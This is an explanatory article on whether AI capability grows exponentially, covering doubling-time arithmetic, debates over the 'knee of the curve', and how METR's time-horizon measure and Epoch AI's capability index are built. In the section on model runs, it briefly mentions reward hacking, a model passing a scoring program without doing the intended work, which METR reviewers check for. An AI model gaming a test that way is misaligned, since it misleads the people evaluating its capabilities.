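# Is AI progress exponential, and how does the date of a reading change what AI seems able to do?

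## What it means to call AI progress exponential

Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Many researchers, company leaders and commentators believe that AI capability grows this way, and that people who judge AI by current systems therefore misjudge it. On this view, people who formed their impression of AI a year ago are picturing a much weaker technology, and people who plan around today's systems will have to deal with much stronger ones. Critics answer that the curves behind the claim measure something narrower than capability, or that exponential growth always slows eventually.

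Most of the argument relies on two measures. One is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR stresses that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can run unattended.

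The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each AI model from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another model's.

### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same factor. Logistic growth, also called an S-curve, starts out almost exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Write *a* for the starting value and *t* for the time elapsed:

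- Linear: y(t) = a + b × t
- Exponential: y(t) = a × 2^(t/d)
- Logistic: y(t) = K / (1 + (K/a − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

Here *b* is the amount gained per period, *K* is the ceiling, and *d* is the doubling time, or how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. In the logistic formula, *d* is the doubling time of the exponential that the curve follows at first. In the table, all three curves start at 1, the doubling time is one period, the linear gain is 1 per period, and the ceiling is 100.

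| Periods | Linear | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

After one period the two columns are almost identical. The logistic column then falls below the exponential one by a percentage roughly equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 13.9 out of 100 it is 13% below 16, and at 39.3 it is 39% below 64. While that share is only a percent or two, the two curves can't be told apart in noisy data.

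The "rule of 72", which the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, is an easy way to convert between doubling times and percentage growth. Something that grows by x% per period doubles in about 72/x periods. A doubling time of 7 months means growth of about 10% a month, and one of 3.6 months means about 21% a month. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by roughly 1,000.

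Kucharski also suggests counting doublings instead of units. If the cases of a disease rise from 500 to 1,000 in a week, then 8,000 sounds far off, but it is only three more doublings, or three weeks at the same pace. The number of doublings rises by one each week, which is linear growth and much easier to think about. A logarithmic scale does the same for a graph. On such an axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much height as the step from 512 to 1,024. Taking base-2 logarithms of the exponential formula gives

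log₂ y(t) = log₂ a + t/d,

a straight line with slope 1/d. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upward, the growth is faster than exponential, meaning that the doubling time itself is getting shorter; if it bends downward, the growth is slower.

One can test for exponential growth without a graph by dividing each value by the one before it and checking whether the factor stays constant. The University of Maryland teaching page *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* applies this test to the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. The factors fall steadily, from 4 to 2.25, 1.78, 1.56 and 1.44, so the squares grow more slowly than an exponential that starts with the same factor, although they also curve upward on linear axes. In everyday speech "exponential" often means only "fast", and a rising curve on linear axes is poor evidence for the stricter meaning.

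### What a shift of some months amounts to

Suppose a quantity grows exponentially, and compare its value at one date with its value *s* months later:

y(t + s) / y(t) = (a × 2^((t+s)/d)) / (a × 2^(t/d)) = 2^(s/d)

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, moving the date by *s* months multiplies the quantity by 2^(s/d). This ratio is the same whatever the starting value, and whether the move starts in 2020 or in 2026.

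The ratio depends on the doubling time, and published estimates for AI differ a good deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every 196 days, or about 7 months, from 2019 to 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives the more recent figure of 3.6 months. Applying the identity to these doubling times gives the following factors.

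| Shift in date | Doubling time 7 months | Doubling time 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.78 |
| 6 months | 1.81 | 3.17 |
| 12 months | 3.28 | 10.1 |

The choice of doubling time changes the growth factor by about a third over three months, but threefold over a year, from 3.3 in one column to 10 in the other. The difference widens because the doubling time is in the exponent, so halving it squares the growth factor. Anyone who says that a year-old test result is out of date should therefore say which doubling time they assume.

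The same identity converts a ratio of measured levels into a time gap. If one model's level is R times another's, the weaker model is d × log₂ R months behind the stronger model's trend, where d is the doubling time in months. A model at half the level is therefore one doubling time behind, which is 7 months at the slower pace and 3.6 months at the faster. The result is only approximate for a single pair, because models arrive in steps and land above or below any fitted line.

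The ratio stays constant, but the absolute gap grows. It equals y(t) × (2^(s/d) − 1), so it doubles every *d* months. Suppose a developer stays six months behind the leader while time horizons double every 7 months. When the follower reaches 60 minutes, the leader is at 109, a gap of 49 minutes. Fourteen months later, the follower is at 4 hours and the leader at about 7 hours and 15 minutes. The gap has grown to more than 3 hours, although the follower is still six months behind and the ratio is the same.

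In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave an example of how people can react differently to the same rate of growth. During the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public did not notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everybody noticed. The number of nodes quadrupled both times, but the increase was 60,000 the first time and 60 million the second.

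### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil used such cases to explain why forecasts of technology fall short. He contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of progress with a "historical exponential" view, and he thought people hold the linear view because a short piece of an exponential curve is almost straight. People remember the latest piece best, so even careful forecasters assume the current pace will continue.

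Over short periods, an exponential curve is close to a straight line. When the time elapsed, s, is small compared with the doubling time, d, the growth factor 2^(s/d) is close to 1 + 0.69 × s/d. With a doubling time of 7 months, the line gives 1.099 times the starting level after one month and the curve gives 1.104, a difference that no AI benchmark could detect. After twelve months the line gives 2.2 and the curve 3.3, and after twenty-four months they give 3.4 and 10.8. Extending the present pace therefore works well for forecasting a month ahead but greatly underestimates growth over two years.

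In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2005), Kurzweil applied the point to the Human Genome Project. Skeptics had doubted that the project could finish in fifteen years, and at year ten they thought they were being proved right, but it finished on schedule.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that growth is faster than exponential because the rate of growth is itself growing. He wrote that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. This claim needs evidence beyond that for exponential growth. When a Nobel laureate on a panel put self-replicating nanomachines a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a century of progress at the current rate would take only 25 calendar years, because the rate doubles every decade. A steady doubling every decade gives about 30 years, so his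 figure was a little low.

In his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) added the idea that has caused the most confusion, that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. He marked the knee on a graph with linear axes. Within weeks of getting the book, Amit Patel objected on his blog, amitp (2005), that "exponential curves do not have knees."

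An exponential curve drawn on ordinary axes has the same shape whatever date it ends on, provided the window has a fixed length and the graph is scaled so that the latest value touches the top. A point *u* months before the right-hand edge stands at 2^(−u/d) of the full height, where *d* is the doubling time in months, and this expression doesn't depend on the date. Graphs drawn in 2016, 2021 and 2026 with the same window therefore differ only in the numbers along their axes. If the window spans ten doublings, the first seven fill only the bottom eighth of the graph and the last three climb the rest, so the curve seems to bend about 70% of the way across. In a window of twenty doublings, the last three take up only 15% of the width, so the bend appears further to the right. Patel quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had noticed in practice that when the curve is plotted again five years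 later, the bend has moved forward five years.

Patel had also called exponentials "scale-free", and a reader corrected him in the comments. An exponential has a scale, its doubling time, but no date on the curve is special.

Kevin Kelly used the argument against the singularity, the supposed moment when technological change becomes too fast to follow. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his blog The Technium, he reproduced a series of plots by Philip Winston. The first curve looks vertical at its right-hand end. When the plot is extended by ten years, the curve looks flat at that point and vertical at the new end, and the same happens with each further extension. Kurzweil had already accepted the mathematics in 2001, when he wrote that growth stays finite and continuous, and that the break exists only from a limited human perspective.

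Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, described that perspective well in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that the curve of technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is a single smooth curve. If today's value is 1 and the doubling time is 7 months, the next two years add 9.8, while the past two years added 0.9. The rise ahead is 10.8 times the rise behind, which is 2^(24/7) again, and an observer two years earlier or later would find the same ratio. Altman's remark is true of every exponential at every point, so it doesn't help show that AI progress is exponential. It also fits poorly with the post's opening claim that "the takeoff has started", because a smooth exponential has no such starting point.

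Something outside the curve can still make one date matter more than another. Kurzweil's book has a parable about a lake on which lily pads double every few days. The owner leaves for a few weeks when the pads cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The size of the lake sets the date of the disaster. One of Patel's readers similarly defended the knee as the point where a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives. That is a sensible point to look for, but finding it takes knowledge of daily life, because the shape of the curve doesn't show where it is.

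A ceiling on growth would also single out a date on the curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis argues that natural growth processes that look exponential eventually turn out to follow S-curves. He argues that Kurzweil's knee could then be roughly the point where the S-curve begins to fall below its exponential, with only about a tenfold increase remaining by his estimate. This is consistent with the logistic formula, which puts the curve about 10% below its exponential at a tenth of the ceiling. A knee in Modis's sense is an early sign of slowing, which is the opposite of what Kurzweil meant.

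### Three claims that share one sentence

People who say that AI progress is exponential may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that some measured series has grown exponentially. METR makes this claim when it reports a steady exponential increase in time horizons. Anyone can check it by plotting the series on a logarithmic scale and looking for a straight line over the range the tests can measure.

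A bolder claim is that capability itself grows exponentially. Whether it does depends on how capability relates to the time horizon. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, or to some power *p* of it, then capability also grows exponentially, with a doubling time of d/p, where d is the doubling time of the time horizon. If capability is proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon, each doubling adds the same amount, so the same data show linear growth. This matters in practice because the ECI comes close to the logarithmic case. Epoch AI intends equal steps on its index to be equally impressive, and when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that correspondence holds, the index rises linearly when the time horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate.

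The remaining claim is that the growth will continue. A fit to past data cannot establish this alone, because the early part of an S-curve, such as a logistic curve, fits an exponential almost perfectly, so the case for continued growth has to rest on what drives it. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its series because it has seen no slowdown, and because with only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity should also temper confidence that there is no ceiling nearby.

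Even careful writers move between these claims without marking the change. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox states in a section heading that AI capability progress is very fast. As evidence, Fox reports that time horizons have doubled about every 7 months, then projects that, if the trend holds, the length of task that models can manage will reach a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. Fox fairly warns that the data are noisy and cover a narrow range of tasks. Still, the text goes from a data series to capability to a forecast within a paragraph, and a busy reader may not notice that the claims about capability and the future need support that the chart does not supply.

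Some of these claims could also be true while others are false. Time horizons could keep doubling while the models' usefulness rises much more slowly, and a series that has been exponential for seven years could flatten in the eighth. Someone who dismisses AI because of a model they tried a year ago is mistaken if the measured series is exponential and tracks the work they care about. Someone who plans for 2028 around the models of 2026 is mistaken only if the growth also continues.

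## Measuring capability by the length of the tasks a model completes

To find a model's time horizon, METR measures how long skilled people take on a few hundred tasks, has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length in human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, either 50% or 80%.

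### Tasks and human times

In January 2026, METR introduced version 1.1 of its task suite, which contains 228 tasks. By METR's count, 66 come from SWAA, a set of very short tasks; 157 from HCAST, a larger collection; and 5 from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

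Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail. It also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals the next problem.

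The people who do the tasks are contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, report in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), that about four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. This gives one very slow person less influence on the result than an ordinary average would. If three people took 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean would be about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 110.

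METR has no valid human completion time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are most common among the long tasks. According to METR, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1 had measured human times, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. The strongest models' time horizons depend heavily on those 26 tasks.

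The human times are also for people new to the work. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. METR therefore thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an everyday job.

### From model runs to a horizon

A language model can't run commands by itself, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages how it uses them. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six independent times on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended work. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

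METR assumes that the model's probability of success, *p*, falls with the task's human time, *t*, along a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This curve has the same mathematical shape as the S-curve of growth, but it describes how one model's success varies with task length. It doesn't imply that progress over the years will level off.

METR estimates the two unknowns, *h* and *β*, separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

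t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is the 80% horizon.

METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of families, then of tasks within those families, then of runs of those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite.

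### A worked example: GPT-5

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 with its first suite. The LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) quoted the results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. So h is 137 minutes, and since 25/137 = (1/4)^(1/β), β is about 0.81. With these two values, the formula gives a success rate for any task length.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
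|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The odds of success decline gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the length multiplies them by 2^(−0.81), or about 0.57. GPT-5 therefore had a fair chance at some tasks well beyond its horizon and failed some far shorter ones.

Models succeed on about half of their attempts at tasks near their 50% time horizon, and much of the variation in success is between tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated runs were independent, METR's curves would imply that all the runs of a given model on a given task end the same way about 60% of the time, but the actual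 figure is 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and making the estimates much more precise requires more tasks.

The formula also gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish such figures, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Even the 80% horizon is less informative than it looks. In a January note on limitations, METR (2026) explained that a curve with only two parameters can't fit high and low success rates separately. If a model gets better at the hard tasks where it succeeds 20% of the time, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at any task.

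### The series from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6

The series begins with OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which has a 50% horizon of 2 seconds according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The table gives METR's estimates for some later models under both versions of the suite, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Opus 4.6 appeared after the switch to version 1.1, and its figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

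| Model | Released | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min (3 to 10 min) | 4 min (2 to 7 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 to 94 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
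| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian criticise several of METR's statistical choices but do not dispute the exponential growth. They call it "entirely empirical" because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

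The doubling time depends on which models and which tasks go into the fit.

| Models included | First suite | Version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR usually rounds 196 days to seven months, but it is closer to six and a half, so the yearly growth here is slightly above the 3.3-fold that a seven-month doubling time implies. The agreement between the two suites in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, and both fits use the same old estimates for those models.

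The growth rate in the second row changes with the choice of tasks. Version 1.1 dropped 15 tasks from the first suite, added 73 and revised 53, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration between versions comes from the choice of tasks.

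Both suites nevertheless show faster growth since 2023 than over the whole period. The estimates are less stable over shorter periods. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 up to then, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's own fit to models since 2024 gave 109 days with the first suite, shorter than the August estimates for both 2024 and 2025.

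### How far off a single horizon can be

METR's published estimates of the task length o3 can complete range from 78 to 121 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which presents the method, gives about 110 minutes. METR's table for the first suite has 94, and version 1.1 has 121. When METR kept the first suite's tasks and changed only the software that runs the tests, it got 78. All four figures fall within the first suite's confidence interval.

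The horizons of the strongest models are the hardest to measure precisely. In March 2026, when Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, METR published a research note that recalculated it under several other defensible assumptions. Some of the results in the note are percentages for recent models in general, and the table converts these into hours for Opus 4.6.

| Assumption | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
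| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Another reasonable curve | down to about 8 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 h |
| Correction for errors in the human times | about 8 h, possibly 5 to 12 h |

The strangest of these results is that counting every task under 15 minutes as solved cuts the model's 50% horizon by a quarter, even though it gives the model a better record than it really had. A logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, so an unexpected failure there has a large effect on the fit. In the GPT-5 example, the fit penalises a failure on a one-minute task about six times as heavily as one on a task at the horizon. Such failures flatten the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without them the curve is steeper, and the 50% horizon shrinks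 while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had a similar effect. Its software had included a regularization term, a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizons of earlier models changed less, so the mistake had also made growth look somewhat faster than it was.

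METR compared about ten other curves and fitting methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted them best, which suggests that METR's separate slopes partly fit noise. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this and improved on the shared slope by letting the relation between human time and difficulty bend. Their curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time hardly predicts how difficult a task is for a model in that range. For several models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The early part of the series is therefore uncertain too, even if the horizon is a fair scale of capability.

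The result for private tasks shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's 50% horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. On four of those five, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0% and 50%, and Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 did well because the RE-Bench tasks are optimisation problems, which it is good at. Leaving out the public tasks changes most other models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%.

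The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. When times contain random errors, the longest recorded times tend to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon responded, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction lowered the horizon by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

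These recalculations all lower the estimate, but METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of them. Because of that selection alone, the true horizon could often be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

### Saturation and the TH2 tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it had few of these for Opus 4.6. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. This is why its confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, extends much further above the estimate than below it. When a random sample of the tasks leaves out most of those the model failed, almost no data remains to show where its success rate drops to 50%, and the fitted horizon can be several days long.

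In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the series and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A month later it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR (2026) could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

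METR lacks the capacity to test every release, and it warns against treating the series as a complete record of the most capable models. As of May 2026, it had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

For its November 2026 update, METR built a new set of tasks, TH2, and tested public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite and include more open-ended ones, some requiring judgement. It also says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

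A doubling time measured with TH2 isn't directly comparable with one measured with version 1.1, because the tasks changed. The move from the first suite to version 1.1 had already shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so a shorter doubling time in the update by Kinniment and colleagues would not by itself show that growth sped up during 2026.

Longer tasks pose a separate problem, because people rarely do months of work as a single task. Cotra points out that nobody could usefully split the debugging of one failing test among several programmers, but a month-long software project divides fairly well into parts that people can build at the same time. Cotra suspects that many such projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, and the difference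 between a one-month and a six-month horizon would mean little. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a whole team would need.

### Why the growth rate is better known than the level

If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor *k*, every horizon would be too long by that factor. On a logarithmic scale, this adds log₂ *k* to every point, which raises the line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. Only errors that affect early and late models differently can change the estimated rate of growth.

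Even those errors have little effect on the doubling time when it is calculated over a long enough period. The horizon grew 21,600-fold in seven years, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 14.4 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, the doubling time would be 6.3 months, and if it were 24 hours, 5.5 months. An error of a factor of 2 in the Opus 4.6 horizon therefore changes the doubling time by less than 10%.

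*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, questioned METR's practice of treating each human time as exactly known. It reanalysed METR's data, carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The confidence intervals also became 14% wider.

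One of the variations accounted for failed human attempts. When METR drops people who gave up or got a task wrong, the task looks easier than it was, because those people would have needed longer than the ones who succeeded. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This increase is about as large as most of the reductions in METR's own note, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high or too low overall.

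ErnestScribbler also names a bias that could alter the doubling time, though nobody can test for it with the public data. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The recorded times for harder tasks would then be too short, and the error would grow with the length of the task. If the recorded time is proportional to the true time raised to a power *a* below 1, the logarithm of every horizon is multiplied by *a*, up to a constant, and the measured doubling time is 1/*a* times the true one. With *a* = 0.9, a true doubling time of 118 days would appear as 131, so growth would be faster than METR reports.

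The rate is still unreliable over short periods or between two neighbouring models. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about 12 hours, up from about five. These figures imply a doubling time of two months. With only the private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. If the Opus 4.5 horizon stays near five hours, the implied doubling time is about five months.

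## Choosing the scale on which progress is plotted

The time horizon and the ECI rank models in mostly the same order, but they give very different pictures of how fast models have improved. On linear axes, the horizon rises steeply for the most recent models, while the ECI rises almost in a straight line. The table compares the two for six models, using METR's version 1.1 horizons and the scores Epoch AI had calculated by 1 September 2026. The last three columns show how much of the total rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 had happened by each release.

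| Model | Horizon | ECI | Rise in horizon | Rise in log horizon | Rise in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 126.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 141.8 | 8% | 52% | 54% |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 147.1 | 16% | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 150.0 | 29% | 77% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 150.0 | 44% | 84% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 155.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

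OpenAI released o3 72% of the way through this period. By then the ECI had completed 72% of its total rise, and the horizon only 16%. The logarithm of the horizon had completed 66% of its rise, and it stays close to the ECI in every row. Most of the contrast between the two pictures therefore comes from the scale of the vertical axis.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the method behind the index, fitted a straight line between their capability score and the logarithm of METR's horizon. The score accounted for 85% of the variation. With *C* for capability on the paper's original scale and *h* for the horizon in minutes, the line is

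h = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

GPT-4 scored 1.60 on that scale, which gives a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which gives about 3 hours. The best models gained roughly 0.55 units a year. Adding 0.55 to *C* multiplies *h* by 7.6 from any starting point, so the same trend is linear in *C* and exponential in *h*. Which description is right depends on what a unit of *C* and a unit of *h* represent.

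### How Epoch AI builds the index

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions from the same results. It comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI applies it to models, treating each benchmark as one question with partial credit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

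score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here σ is the same logistic function as in METR's success curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

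| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Models that take several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an easy test and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, model B scores 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard test. B's scores put its ability 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2.2 units below the hard test's, so C is 4.4 units above A. Neither test measures both A and C well, because A would get about 1% on the hard test and C about 99% on the easy one.

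Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It does not use release dates or computing power, so the method does not force the index to rise in a straight line over time. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 264 models and 59 benchmarks in the current fit, up from an earlier count of 41 benchmarks. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is compatible with a wide range of capabilities.

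The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, percentage differences between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score was 66% higher than GPT-4's on the older scale and is 19% higher on the newer one.

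### What the assumed curve contributes

Equal steps stay equal when a scale's zero and unit change, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and Epoch AI intends the ECI to work this way. But the spacing of the steps depends on the link function σ, which converts a gap between capability and difficulty into a score.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes a rise in score from 50% to 60% worth 0.41 units of capability and a rise from 85% to 95% worth 1.21. The second rise counts for about three times as much because of the choice of curve, not because anyone has observed this difference.

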